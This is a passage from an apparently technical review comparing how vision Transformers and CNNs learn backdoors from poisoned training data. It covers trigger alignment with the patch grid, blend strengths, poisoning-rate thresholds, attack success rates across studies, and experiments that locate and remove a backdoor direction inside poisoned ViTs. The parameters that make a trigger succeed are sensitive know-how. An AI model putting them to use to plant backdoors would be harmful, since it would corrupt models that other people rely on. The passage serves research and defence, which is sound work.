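A blended trigger changes every square to (1 − α)·xⱼ + α·tⱼ, where tⱼ is the part of the pattern that falls on square j. The token becomes

(1 − α)·E·xⱼ + α·E·tⱼ + pⱼ

With α = 0.02, the pattern contributes 2% of the mixture in every token, so no token stands out. If the pattern raises all 196 scores by the same amount δ, every term in the softmax is multiplied by e^δ. This factor cancels, so the attention weights do not change.

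The evidence has to pass through the value vectors instead. If the trigger adds the same small vector u to every value vector, the head's output also shifts by u, however the head distributes its attention, because the attention weights add up to 1. The shift is easier to detect in the output because differences between ordinary tokens partly average out. With 196 independent tokens and equal weights, those differences shrink by a factor of √196 = 14. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, barely detectable in a single token, therefore becomes 1.4 standard deviations in the average. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring patches of a photograph resemble each other, so their tokens are not independent.

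Average pooling in a CNN accumulates weak evidence similarly, so attention gives a faint trigger no obvious advantage. A ViT may even have more to learn than a CNN, because a picture such as Hello Kitty puts a different fragment into each square. As Karayalçin and colleagues point out, the model must then find different features in different tokens. An attack could still be strong, because the MLPs can amplify a faint signal within each token, and later attention layers can then give high scores to the tokens where it is clearest.

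### What position may change

A CNN filter that has learned a trigger in one corner also responds to it in another. A ViT also shares weights across positions, but in larger steps. It applies the same matrix E to every square, so moving an aligned trigger by exactly 16 pixels leaves E·xⱼ unchanged and changes only the position vector.

If we ignore the rescaling before each layer, the score splits into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on position:

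s = q·W_K·E·xⱼ/√d + q·W_K·pⱼ/√d

Here W_K is the matrix that produces the keys. If an attacker always poisons the top left corner, the model might learn a content part of 5 and a position part of 3. The trigger would then score 8 in that corner and get 94% of the attention. Elsewhere, with a position part of 0, it would score 5 and get 43%. Training could also produce a position part near zero, in which case the trigger would work equally well anywhere.

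Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby squares have similar position vectors, as do squares in the same row or column, so a trigger that moves by one square may keep much of its position part. They also found that training a ViT-Base/16 without position vectors lowered its accuracy from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test with five labelled ImageNet images per class, so that model evidently got most of what it needed from the content of the squares.

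CNNs can also be sensitive to a trigger's position. The MNIST network in BadNets ends in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each location, so it can learn a backdoor that responds only to a trigger in one corner. Global average pooling largely prevents this.

### Evidence from adversarial patches

In 2021 and 2022 several groups examined how a single token can affect a trained ViT. They used adversarial patches, small regions whose pixels an attacker optimises until the model misclassifies the image. The models were clean and their weights stayed fixed, so the results do not measure backdoors, in which training adapts the weights to a fixed trigger.

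Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made the most careful comparison in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained DeiT-small and ResNet50 with the same recipe, and the two models reached similar clean accuracy. One 16 by 16 adversarial patch, aligned with the grid, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. When they placed the patch without regard to the grid, the rate for DeiT-small fell to 47.9%.

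They also moved finished patches without optimising them further. A patch moved by one pixel fooled DeiT-small on about 0.3% of images, while a patch moved by 16 pixels along one axis fooled it on about 8%. For the smaller DeiT-tiny, the rates were roughly 2.5% and 29%. On the ResNets, the rate never exceeded 1% after a move. The DeiT results match the formula for the token, since a move of 16 pixels preserves E·xⱼ and a move of one pixel does not. A backdoor trigger need not be so fragile, because shifting a plain coloured square by one pixel barely changes the network's input.

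Two other results suggest that attention caused the weakness. Gu, Tresp and Qin divided the scores by a number T greater than 1 before the softmax, which flattens the weights. With T = 2, the 94% in the example above becomes 22%. This change made DeiT more resistant and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts images into the same squares but has no attention, was fooled about as often as ResNet50.

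But training details can matter just as much. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10 from the same paper, adding two normalisation techniques to a ResNet18 raised its fooling rate from 35.9% to 71.1%, a larger change than the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) changed 0.5% of an image's pixels, varied how concentrated the changes were, and measured how many images each model still classified correctly. With all the changes in one square, DeiT-S (another name for DeiT-small) got 7.9% right and ResNet50 got 24%. When the changes could fall anywhere, the ranking reversed, with DeiT-S at 3.6% and ResNet50 at 0.2%. It also reversed when the changes stayed in one square but were faint, limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. DeiT-S then got 66.8% right and ResNet50 got 51.2%. A ViT is thus weaker than a CNN mainly when a strong perturbation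 fills one token, which agrees with the softmax arithmetic.

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one token can attract attention from nearly all the others at once. The queries in an attention head can form a tight cluster some distance from the keys. If an attacker moves one key towards that cluster, that key becomes the best match for most queries.

Ordinary attacks made little use of this. Lovisotto and colleagues split the gradient, the signal that guides the attacker's optimisation, into a part that flows through the attention weights and a part that flows through the values. The first part was typically about 20 times smaller. The softmax helps to explain why, because a small change in score changes the weight a at a rate of a·(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50%, but only 0.06 at 94% and 0.005 at 0.5%. When Lovisotto and colleagues added an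 explicit reward for attracting the CLS token's attention, ViT-B's accuracy under attack fell from 13.5% to 2.6%. ResNet50's accuracy under the ordinary attack was 55.1%, but the patch sat in the top left corner, and they note that a central patch could hurt a CNN more.

Backdoor training also relies on gradients, so a poisoned ViT may learn to carry the trigger through its value vectors before it learns to give the trigger much attention, or without ever doing so. This is an inference from clean models, and Lovisotto and colleagues left the effect on training to future work.

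### Attention weight is not influence

The 94% in the softmax example is the trigger's attention weight, not its share of the decision. A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds the results, so a token with a large weight contributes very little if its value vector is tiny. A token with a weight of 0.94 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.094, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.2, more than twice as long.

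Trained models do behave like this. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured both factors in BERT, a language Transformer, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). The marker that separates two passages of text received very large attention weights, but its transformed value vectors were so short that it contributed little. For this marker, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

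Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention from many others. They found two kinds of these "sinks" in a large DINOv2 model, a ViT trained without labels. Some, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same update to every token. The attention maps alone could not distinguish the two kinds.

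A sink affects a head's output even if its value vector is zero. If a trigger takes 94% of a head's attention and contributes nothing, the head's output shrinks to 6% of what it would have been. Fesser and colleagues found a related effect in sinks with short value vectors. Setting the vectors to zero changed little, but blocking attention to the sinks disrupted the model because the softmax then shifted that weight to other tokens. By shrinking the head's output, a trigger could suppress evidence for the true class, but something else would still have to supply evidence for the target class.

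The residual stream dilutes a head's output further. If the CLS token has length 10 and a head adds an update of length 1, even an update made entirely of trigger information changes the token by only a tenth of its length. But twelve layers that each add a small update in the same direction can change the prediction.

In later layers, a token also contains information from squares other than its own. Suppose every image token gives the trigger 43% of its attention in one layer, and the CLS token then attends equally to all 196 image tokens in the next. The second layer's attention map shows a weight of only 0.5% on the trigger's square, but about 43% of what the CLS token collects from the first layer's updates came from the trigger. Attention rollout, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues and Gu, Tresp and Qin both used for their visualisations, accounts for this mixing by multiplying the attention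 matrices of successive layers, but it still ignores the value vectors.

For the same reasons, a bright spot on an attention map is weak evidence of a trigger. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how clean ViTs often concentrate attention on uniform background. In vision-language models, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing such sinks changed the attention map but barely changed the answers. The absence of a bright spot is also weak evidence of safety. Yuan and colleagues saw little change in attention for a misaligned trigger that had an ASR above 90%.

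The calculation also depends on the type of Transformer. Swin, a widely used variant, computes attention within local windows and has no CLS token. In a window of 49 tokens, a trigger token that scores 5 against zeros gets 76% of the attention, compared with 43% among 196 tokens, but only from tokens in its own window. Its influence spreads gradually as the windows shift between layers. The classifier then uses an average over all tokens, much as in a CNN. Gu, Tresp and Qin found that Swin was about as resistant to adversarial patches as CNNs, and that flattening its attention weights barely helped.

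## Experiments that poison both architectures in the same way

The softmax arithmetic suggests that a ViT should readily learn a strong trigger that fills one token, but should have no particular advantage in learning a faint trigger spread over the whole image. Three studies have poisoned ViTs and CNNs side by side, with different results. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (2024), by Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, found ViTs clearly more vulnerable than CNNs. Doan and colleagues found hardly any difference, and Yuan and colleagues found that which architecture was more vulnerable depended on the trigger.

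Each group treated all its own networks alike, but the treatments had little in common.

| | Subramanya and colleagues | Doan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
| ViTs | ViT-Base, CaiT | ViT, DeiT | DeiT-T, DeiT-S |
| CNNs | VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 | VGG11, ResNet18, BiT | ResNet18, ResNet50 |
| Training on poisoned data | Last layer only, 10 epochs | Fine-tuning from ImageNet-21k | Fine-tuning from ImageNet, 1 epoch |
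| Poisoning rate | 0.05% (600 images) | Under 10% | 10% |
| Triggers | Patch, hidden trigger, WaNet | Patch, WaNet | Patch, blended |
| ASR of the ViTs | 29–82% | 96–100% | 21–99% |
| ASR of the CNNs | 13–63% | 89–100% | 92–100% |

### Frozen backbones on ImageNet

Subramanya and colleagues ran each attack on ten pairs of source and target classes from ImageNet, such as lighter and bee. The table shows the average ASR over the ten pairs, in percent.

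| Network | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
| CaiT | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| VGG16 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| ResNet50 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| PatchConv | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResMLP | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

CaiT, a deeper ViT with extra attention layers for the final prediction, has a slightly higher average attack success rate than ViT. Subramanya and colleagues describe CaiT as less robust later in their paper, but their abstract calls ViT the least robust architecture. CaiT's higher average comes entirely from the hidden-trigger attack. Results for that attack are hard to compare across networks because the attacker optimises the poisoned images against a network's internal features, and some networks' features may be easier to imitate.

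The ASR varied widely between pairs of classes. In the hidden-trigger results from Subramanya and colleagues' 2022 preprint, the standard deviation across pairs was 15 points for ViT-Base and 17 for ResNet50. Both networks faced the same ten pairs, so comparing them pair by pair is more informative than comparing their averages. ViT-Base had the higher ASR in nine pairs and tied in the tenth (hotdog and toyshop, at 60%). The mean difference was 26.6 points, with a standard error of about 6, so the choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the gap.

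The choice of CNN matters more. On BadNets, VGG16 is less than 7 points below ViT-Base but more than 10 points above ResNet50, so a study with VGG16 as its only CNN would have reported a much smaller gap between the architectures than one with only ResNet50. Other work also finds VGG networks easy to poison. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of trigger settings on CNNs, reports a higher ASR for VGG than for the other networks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. *BackdoorBench* (2024) compared three CNNs and found BadNets especially effective on VGG19.

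PatchConv is a CNN that ends in an attention block instead of average pooling. If attention at the last step were enough to give a trigger extra weight, PatchConv should have a higher ASR than an ordinary CNN. Its average ASR is almost the same as ResNet50's, but the two networks differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the earlier layers matter more.

The frozen backbone limits what any of these numbers can mean. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, give a formula that makes this clear. Let φ(x) be the features that reach the last layer, and let v be the average change in those features when the attacker adds the trigger. If w_c and w_k are the last layer's weights for the target class c and another class k, the trigger raises the target's score relative to class k by

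(w_c − w_k)·v

When the whole network trains on poisoned data, both factors can grow. The backbone can learn features that respond more strongly to the trigger, which makes v longer, and the last layer can learn to use them. When the backbone is frozen after clean training, only the weights w can change, because v is fixed.

Suppose the true class's logit is 6 higher than the target's on a clean image. If v has length 2, w_c − w_k needs a component of more than 3 along v to flip the prediction. If v has length 0.5, the component has to exceed 12, and the last layer may not be able to reach that without disturbing its predictions on clean images.

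Poisoning therefore could not change the attention layers in this study. ViT-Base's higher ASR suggests that a small square trigger shifts ViT-Base's features further, or more consistently, than ResNet50's. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's blocks preserve low-level features deep into the network.

Another possible explanation is that the same learning rate can train one network's last layer faster than another's, because in this kind of training the size of each update to that layer grows with the size of the features.

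These ASRs would probably be higher if all the layers had been trained. *SoK* concludes from experiments on CNNs that a backdoor is more effective when the model trains from scratch or has many trainable layers. The frozen-backbone results can't show whether full training would preserve the ranking.

### Replacing attention with fixed mixing

Subramanya and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They replaced the self-attention in ViT-Small with the layers ResMLP uses to combine tokens. They kept the rest of the design, including the CLS token and position vectors, and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet.

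ResMLP's layers compute Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ for token i, where zⱼ is token j and M is a matrix that, unlike the attention weights, is the same for every image. A trigger in square j gets the weight Mᵢⱼ whatever it looks like, so it cannot increase its own weight.

| | ViT-Small | ViT-Small without attention |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, BadNets | 69.0% | 54.4% |
| ASR, hidden trigger | 56.2% | 37.4% |
| ASR, WaNet | 27.4% | 20.4% |
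| Average ASR | 50.9% | 37.4% |
| Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 72.7% |

The change lowered ViT-Small's attack success rate (ASR) to about the level of the ResNets. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that attention itself raises the ASR. Similarly, in the earlier experiment with adversarial patches, the patches fooled the attention-free MLP-Mixer about as often as ResNet50.

The modified network also lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy, so perhaps it just had poorer features. There is some reason to doubt this, because less accurate networks are not always harder to poison. ResNet18 is about 7 points less accurate than ResNet50 but has a slightly higher average ASR.

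The WaNet result is harder to explain. Subramanya and colleagues propose that fixed weights stop one or a few tokens from dominating the features. WaNet's warp changes nearly every token, so none should stand out, yet its ASR fell by about a quarter. The ASR for BadNets, whose small square does stand out, fell by only about a fifth. Attention seems to make triggers in general more effective, at least in a frozen backbone, and dominant tokens can explain only part of that effect.

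### Fine-tuning on smaller datasets

Doan and colleagues started all five of their networks from checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They then fine-tuned the networks, including the backbones, on poisoned versions of three smaller datasets, and almost every attack worked.

Of the 30 results for the patch trigger and WaNet, 29 are above 90%. The exception is VGG11 on Tiny ImageNet, which scored 88.6% with the patch trigger. With that trigger, ViT scored higher than ResNet18 by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on GTSRB and 1.9 on Tiny ImageNet. DeiT was less consistent, and on Tiny ImageNet it scored about a point below BiT, the large CNN. With WaNet, BiT matched or exceeded both ViTs on all three datasets, but every network scored at least 98%.

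Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, which is fair for this setting. They add that the patch trigger seems slightly more successful on ViTs, based on differences of one or two percentage points. The test set is large enough to detect such differences, since an ASR near 98% on 9,000 images has a sampling error of only about 0.15 points. But retraining the same network with a different random seed might change the ASR by as much, and the tables give only one figure for each network.

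Models with a saturated ASR can also differ in clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, WaNet succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images for ViT, BiT and ResNet18. But ViT's clean accuracy was only 77.5% after WaNet, compared with 86.5% after BadNets, and BiT's was 75.9% compared with 81.0%, while ResNet18's barely changed. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect would have had more reason to suspect the two large models.

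### One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned official DeiT and ResNet checkpoints for one epoch with 10% of the images poisoned. Their patch trigger was a white square in the top left corner. Their blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture, mixed into the images at a strength of 0.02 or 0.04 in training and 0.2 in testing.

| Network | 16 by 16 square on the grid | Same square shifted by 8 pixels | Blended, 0.02 | Blended, 0.04 |
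|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.3% | 91.1% | 21.2% | 91.5% |
| DeiT-S | 96.3% | 94.0% | 21.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 91.5% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| ResNet50 | 94.1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 99.9% |

When the square lined up with the grid, both DeiTs had a higher ASR than both ResNets. Yuan and colleagues then shifted it 8 pixels right and 8 down, so it covered a quarter of each of four tokens. The ASR fell by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 on DeiT-S, but rose by less than a point on the ResNets. This fits the calculation for a split trigger, where a ViT must learn four fragments instead of one fixed vector. The drop was modest, so the DeiTs evidently learned most of the fragments. The shift also lowered clean accuracy on DeiT-T from 70.8% to 67.6%.

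Yuan and colleagues conclude that attention makes ViTs more sensitive to triggers that fill a square of the grid. Their results support this only when the trigger lines up with the grid. With the shifted trigger, ResNet18 was more sensitive than DeiT-T, and ResNet50 was marginally more sensitive than DeiT-S. An attacker who knows the victim's grid can easily align the trigger, but one who places a 16 by 16 trigger at random will almost never align it. The experiment tested only one shifted position, the one that splits the trigger most evenly across grid squares.

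The blended trigger produced by far the largest gap in the three studies. At a strength of 0.02, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 102. The ResNets learned this pattern well enough to reach about 95%, while the DeiTs reached about 21%. At 0.04 the same pixel becomes 104, and the DeiTs rose above 90%.

But the attack's success on the ResNets came with a large loss of clean accuracy. At a strength of 0.02, ResNet18 fell from 69.1% to 58.7% and ResNet50 from 76.1% to 69.2%, while the DeiTs lost less than a percentage point. A user who tested the poisoned ResNet18 on clean images would notice the ten-point drop, so this was a poor backdoor despite its high ASR. The ResNets' behaviour may also have changed more in one epoch at the chosen learning rate, in which case part of the gap between the architectures reflects the speed of fine-tuning.

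### The effect of trigger type in other experiments

*Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial replication. The team mainly studied Vim, a network that scans tokens in sequence instead of using attention, but they also fine-tuned ResNet18 and DeiT-T on poisoned ImageNet and averaged the results of three runs. A patch trigger at 2% poisoning had an attack success rate of 95.5% on DeiT-T and 75.9% on ResNet18, while a blended trigger at 1% had rates of 92.2% and 98.6%, respectively.

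The gaps are in the same direction as in Yuan and colleagues' results, but their sizes are very different. The gap is about 20 points instead of 5 for the patch trigger, and about 6 instead of 74 for the blended trigger. Two groups have found that, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, patch triggers work better on DeiT and blended triggers work better on ResNet, but neither group has a stable estimate of the size of these differences.

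Two CNNs can again differ more than a CNN and a transformer do. Lee and colleagues also tested MambaOut, a recent convolutional design, and the patch trigger reached only 35.3% on it. That is 40 points below ResNet18, twice the gap between ResNet18 and DeiT-T.

Results differ for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports backdoors on three Transformers trained on driving scenes. It finds the attack about as effective on Swin as on ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, but less reliable on ViT-Base and DeiT-S. The paper suggests this is because global exchange between tokens weakens the signal from a small, local trigger.

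Subramanya et al. and Yuan et al. used the same global exchange between tokens to explain why ViTs are more vulnerable to small triggers. Softmax attention can make them more or less vulnerable, because a trigger token's share of the attention depends on how far its score exceeds those of the other tokens. Global attention alone doesn't determine which occurs, so an explanation based on it needs measurements of the attention scores as well as the ASR.

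*BadRes* (2022) also found BadNets less effective than a blended trigger on ViTs. The same was true on BEiT, a ViT pretrained to fill in hidden squares of an image, where the blended trigger reached 90.75%. The paper suggests that this pretraining protects BEiT against pasted triggers. It may, but BadNets was also the weaker attack on the ordinary ViT, so the result is weak evidence for that explanation. The size of the patch and the strength of the blend can determine which trigger is more effective on a given network.

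### Thresholds in poisoning rate and trigger strength

The ASR often jumps from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of poisoning rates or trigger strengths. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned DeiT-T with the aligned white square, the ASR was 0.02% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 94.2% at 2%. Raising the rate to 10% added only two points. The ASR jumped similarly when the blended trigger's strength doubled from 0.02 to 0.04.

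An attack could fail on both architectures, succeed on only one, or succeed equally on both, even if the architectures differ little. Suppose one network learns a trigger once the poisoning rate passes 0.8% and another needs 1.6%. At 0.5% the attack fails on both. At 1% it succeeds on only one, which looks like a large difference in vulnerability. At 5% it succeeds equally on both. Doan and colleagues worked in the range where every attack succeeds, while the faint blended trigger of Yuan and colleagues fell between the thresholds of DeiT and ResNet. *SoK* reports the same pattern among CNNs, where ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up with VGG as the poisoning rate rose.

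The amount of poisoned data needed to plant a backdoor depends on the whole training procedure, not only the architecture. Adding white squares to 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 images, failed to plant a backdoor in DeiT-T. Subramanya and colleagues needed only 600 poisoned images to reach an ASR of about 70% on ViT-Base, with most of the network frozen. They trained for ten epochs instead of one, used a learning rate a hundred times higher, and had to redirect only one class.

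*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) ran into the same problem when testing a defence on three sizes of ViT. BadNets failed on ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16 at the usual 1% poisoning rate, so the experimenters raised the rate to 10%. That is sensible for testing a defence, which needs a working backdoor to remove. But if researchers raise the rate whenever an attack fails on a ViT and report only the final ASR, the literature will make ViTs look easier to poison than they are.

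Measuring the poisoning rate at which each network reaches a given ASR, such as 50%, would be more informative. This comparison would not saturate, and it would show whether a 70-point gap in ASR reflects a tenfold difference in the poison required or a difference of a few percent.

### Training from scratch and pretraining

Lee and colleagues also trained ResNet18 and DeiT-T from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Here the CNN was more vulnerable. Over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 91.5% for ResNet18 and 62.3% for DeiT-T. Over ten attacks on GTSRB, the averages were 80.5% for ResNet18 and 63.4% for DeiT-T.

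On five of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks in these averages, including BadNets and the blended trigger, DeiT-T was ahead of ResNet18 or less than a point behind, but it was far behind on the other six. WaNet reached 94.5% on ResNet18 and 27.4% on DeiT-T. ISSBA, which hides a different faint trigger in each image, reached 99.9% on ResNet18 and 1.4% on DeiT-T. On GTSRB, however, it reached almost 100% on both. Leaving out ISSBA alone would reduce the average gap on CIFAR-10 from 29 points to 22.

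The WaNet result is especially useful because Doan and colleagues ran the same attack on the same dataset. Their DeiT, which started from an ImageNet-21k checkpoint, reached 99.99%, compared with 27.4% for Lee and colleagues' DeiT-T, which started from random weights. The experiments also differed in model size and other details, but pretraining probably caused much of the difference. A ViT may have difficulty detecting a subtle warp until it has learned how neighbouring squares relate.

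Among the comparisons from 2025 and 2026, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its trigger makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, like a chessboard, and is added only to images of the target class, which keep their correct labels. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, four CNNs reached between 89% and 99%, while ViT-Small reached 35.8% and CCT, a compact Transformer, reached 50.2%.

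They then fine-tuned all the weights of ImageNet checkpoints on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The ASR was 82.1% for ResNet50, 84.5% for ConvNeXt and 79.2% for Swin. The gap between ResNet50 and Swin was about 3 points, compared with the earlier gap of some 60 points between ResNet18 and ViT-Small.

Pretraining changed between these experiments, but the images also became larger, the share of poisoned images rose tenfold, and Swin replaced ViT-Small. Swin attends within local windows and resembles a CNN in other ways, so it might have matched the CNNs even without pretraining. Poisoning the same ViT-Small with and without a pretrained checkpoint would isolate the effect of pretraining.

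Yang and colleagues suggest that Transformers need more data, and that networks which learn the clean task well also learn the backdoor well. ViT-Small had a clean accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 94.6% for ResNet18. This explanation may hold for a faint trigger with correct labels, where the network gains little from using the trigger. It does not hold for every attack. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DeiT-T was also less accurate than ResNet18 but learned the BadNets trigger almost perfectly.

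When Yang and colleagues doubled the strength of the trigger at test time, ViT-Small's ASR rose from 35.8% to 79.6% without further training. With 100 poisoned images instead of 20, the ASR reached 94.6% at double strength. A low ASR at one fixed strength can therefore mean that the network has learned the trigger but responds to it weakly.

### Model size and the size of the squares

Researchers often compare networks of different sizes. ViT-Base has about 86 million weights and ResNet50 about 26 million, so the difference in their vulnerability may come partly from size. The evidence on size alone is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that a larger Vim had a lower ASR than a smaller one with the patch trigger (82.4% versus 99.2%), but Yuan and colleagues found DeiT-T and DeiT-S equally vulnerable to the aligned square.

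The size of a ViT's squares also matters. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) reports that ViT-L-14 was more robust than ViT-B-32 and suggests that its smaller squares were the reason. The experiments used a trigger of 22 by 22 pixels, which can fit inside one 32 by 32 square and fill almost half of it. With 14 by 14 squares, the same trigger always covers parts of at least four tokens and sometimes nine. This explanation agrees with the measured effect of moving a trigger off the grid. However, ViT-L-14 is also a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of square size.

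Subramanya and colleagues emphasise their comparison of ViT-Base with ResNet50, but their ViT-Small is a fairer match in size, with about 22 million weights to ResNet50's 26 million. Using it instead of ViT-Base reduces the average gap from 17.8 points to 11.1. The direction of the gap also depends on the trigger. ViT-Small is ahead by 16.6 points on BadNets and 21.4 on the hidden trigger, both of which use a small square at test time, but it is 4.8 points behind on WaNet, which distorts the whole image.

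At similar model sizes in the frozen-backbone study, the ViT is more vulnerable to a small local trigger, while the CNN is more vulnerable to a subtle change across the image. This is roughly the same pattern as with fine-tuning on ImageNet. The WaNet difference is much less certain than the difference for patch triggers because it is small and comes from one checkpoint of each network.

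## Following a trigger through the layers of a poisoned Transformer

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a trigger works but not where in the network it takes effect. Karayalçin and colleagues studied this by comparing poisoned ViTs' activations on the same images with and without the trigger. They downloaded 48 poisoned ViT-Base/16 models from BackdoorBench, covering seven attacks, three datasets and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Their main results come from the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%.

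BadNets, TrojanNN and the blended attack use the same pattern in every image. WaNet warps the image, and BPP reduces the number of colour levels. SSBA and InputAware generate a different trigger for each image, and SSBA's is a faint hidden pattern.

### The backdoor direction

For a given layer, let aᵢ be the activations for clean image i and a′ᵢ the activations for the same image with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the average difference over n images:

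r = (1/n) Σᵢ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)

Suppose a layer had only two activations per image. One image gives (2, 1) when clean and (5, 6) with the trigger, a difference of (3, 5). Another gives (4, 0) when clean and (7, 3) with the trigger, a difference of (3, 3). The average of the two differences is r = (3, 4). The clean activations differ between the two images, but each difference compares an image with itself, so r mostly reflects the trigger.

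Karayalçin and colleagues calculated two versions of r. One uses only the CLS token and has 768 entries. The other joins all 197 tokens into one vector of 151,296 entries, so it can represent a different change at each position.

Any change to the images produces an average difference, even if it doesn't affect the prediction. *ProjLens* (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise triggers from the internal image features of backdoored models that process both images and text. The classifier reached F1 scores (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 82% to 98% on three of the attacks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features in a language model that identified triggered text almost perfectly, but warns that how well a feature identifies triggers is a poor guide to whether it causes the behaviour. To test whether the direction has a causal role, Karayalçin and colleagues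 intervened on it in two ways.

### Adding and subtracting the direction

In activation steering, the experimenter changes the activations at one layer while the model processes an image. Adding r to a clean image's activations should activate the backdoor, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should restore the correct class. In the example, adding r moves a new clean image from (1, 2) to (4, 6). Subtracting r moves the triggered image from (5, 6) to (2, 2), close to its clean position of (2, 1).

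Karayalçin and colleagues summed the results of both interventions at each layer and chose the layer where the total rose most from the previous layer. The table gives averages in percent, along with the results of removing the direction from the weights.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| ASR before any intervention | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
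| Clean images sent to the target class by adding r to the CLS token | 59.3 | 62.1 | 89.0 | 67.6 |
| The same, adding r to all tokens | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 93.7 |
| Triggered images corrected by subtracting r from the CLS token | 22.8 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, subtracting r from all tokens | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 |
| ASR after weight removal | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Triggered images classified correctly after weight removal | 84.6 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
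| Clean accuracy before weight removal | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| Clean accuracy after weight removal | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 82.0 |

Adding the direction works much better than subtracting it, especially when the change affects only the CLS token. This is probably because the image tokens still carry the trigger after the subtraction, so later layers can copy it to the CLS token again. The experimenters didn't tune the steering strength, so better results may be possible.

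How much a successful test reveals depends on the layer. In the earliest layers, adding the all-token version of a fixed trigger is almost the same as putting the trigger on the image. For a blended trigger of strength α, the average change to square j is α·(tⱼ − x̄ⱼ), where tⱼ is the pattern and x̄ⱼ is the average image. With α = 0.2, blending a pixel of brightness 100 with a pattern pixel of 200 gives 120. If the average brightness at that pixel is 120, adding the average change gives 116. The backdoor should respond to an image this close to the blended one.

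This doesn't work for WaNet. Warping many images and then averaging them gives the same picture as warping their average. The average of thousands of photographs is a nearly uniform blur, which a slight warp barely changes. The average difference at the input is therefore close to zero, even though the difference between each image and its warped copy is visible. In line with this, Karayalçin and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector to all tokens in the earliest layers did not reach the normal ASR for WaNet, BPP or InputAware. If a fixed vector works a few layers later, the network must have turned many different pixel changes into a common signal.

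The last layers pose a different problem. By that point the model has almost finished classifying triggered images as the target class, so r also contains the difference between that class and the others. Adding such a vector could make even a clean model classify an image as the target class. The middle layers therefore provide the most useful evidence about the trigger itself.

### Removing the direction from the weights

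The other test changes the model permanently. First, r is scaled to length 1. Each matrix W that writes into the residual stream then becomes

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

For any input z, the original matrix outputs Wz. The product rᵀWz measures how much of that output lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part. Karayalçin and colleagues applied this change to the embedding matrix and to the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer, using one direction per model.

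In the two-dimensional example, r becomes (0.6, 0.8). The triggered image at (5, 6) has a component of 7.8 along r, and removing it leaves (0.32, −0.24). Its clean version at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and removing that leaves (0.8, −0.6). The distance between the two shrinks from 5.8 to 0.6. The clean image also loses some information, but in a real ViT the operation removes only one of 768 dimensions.

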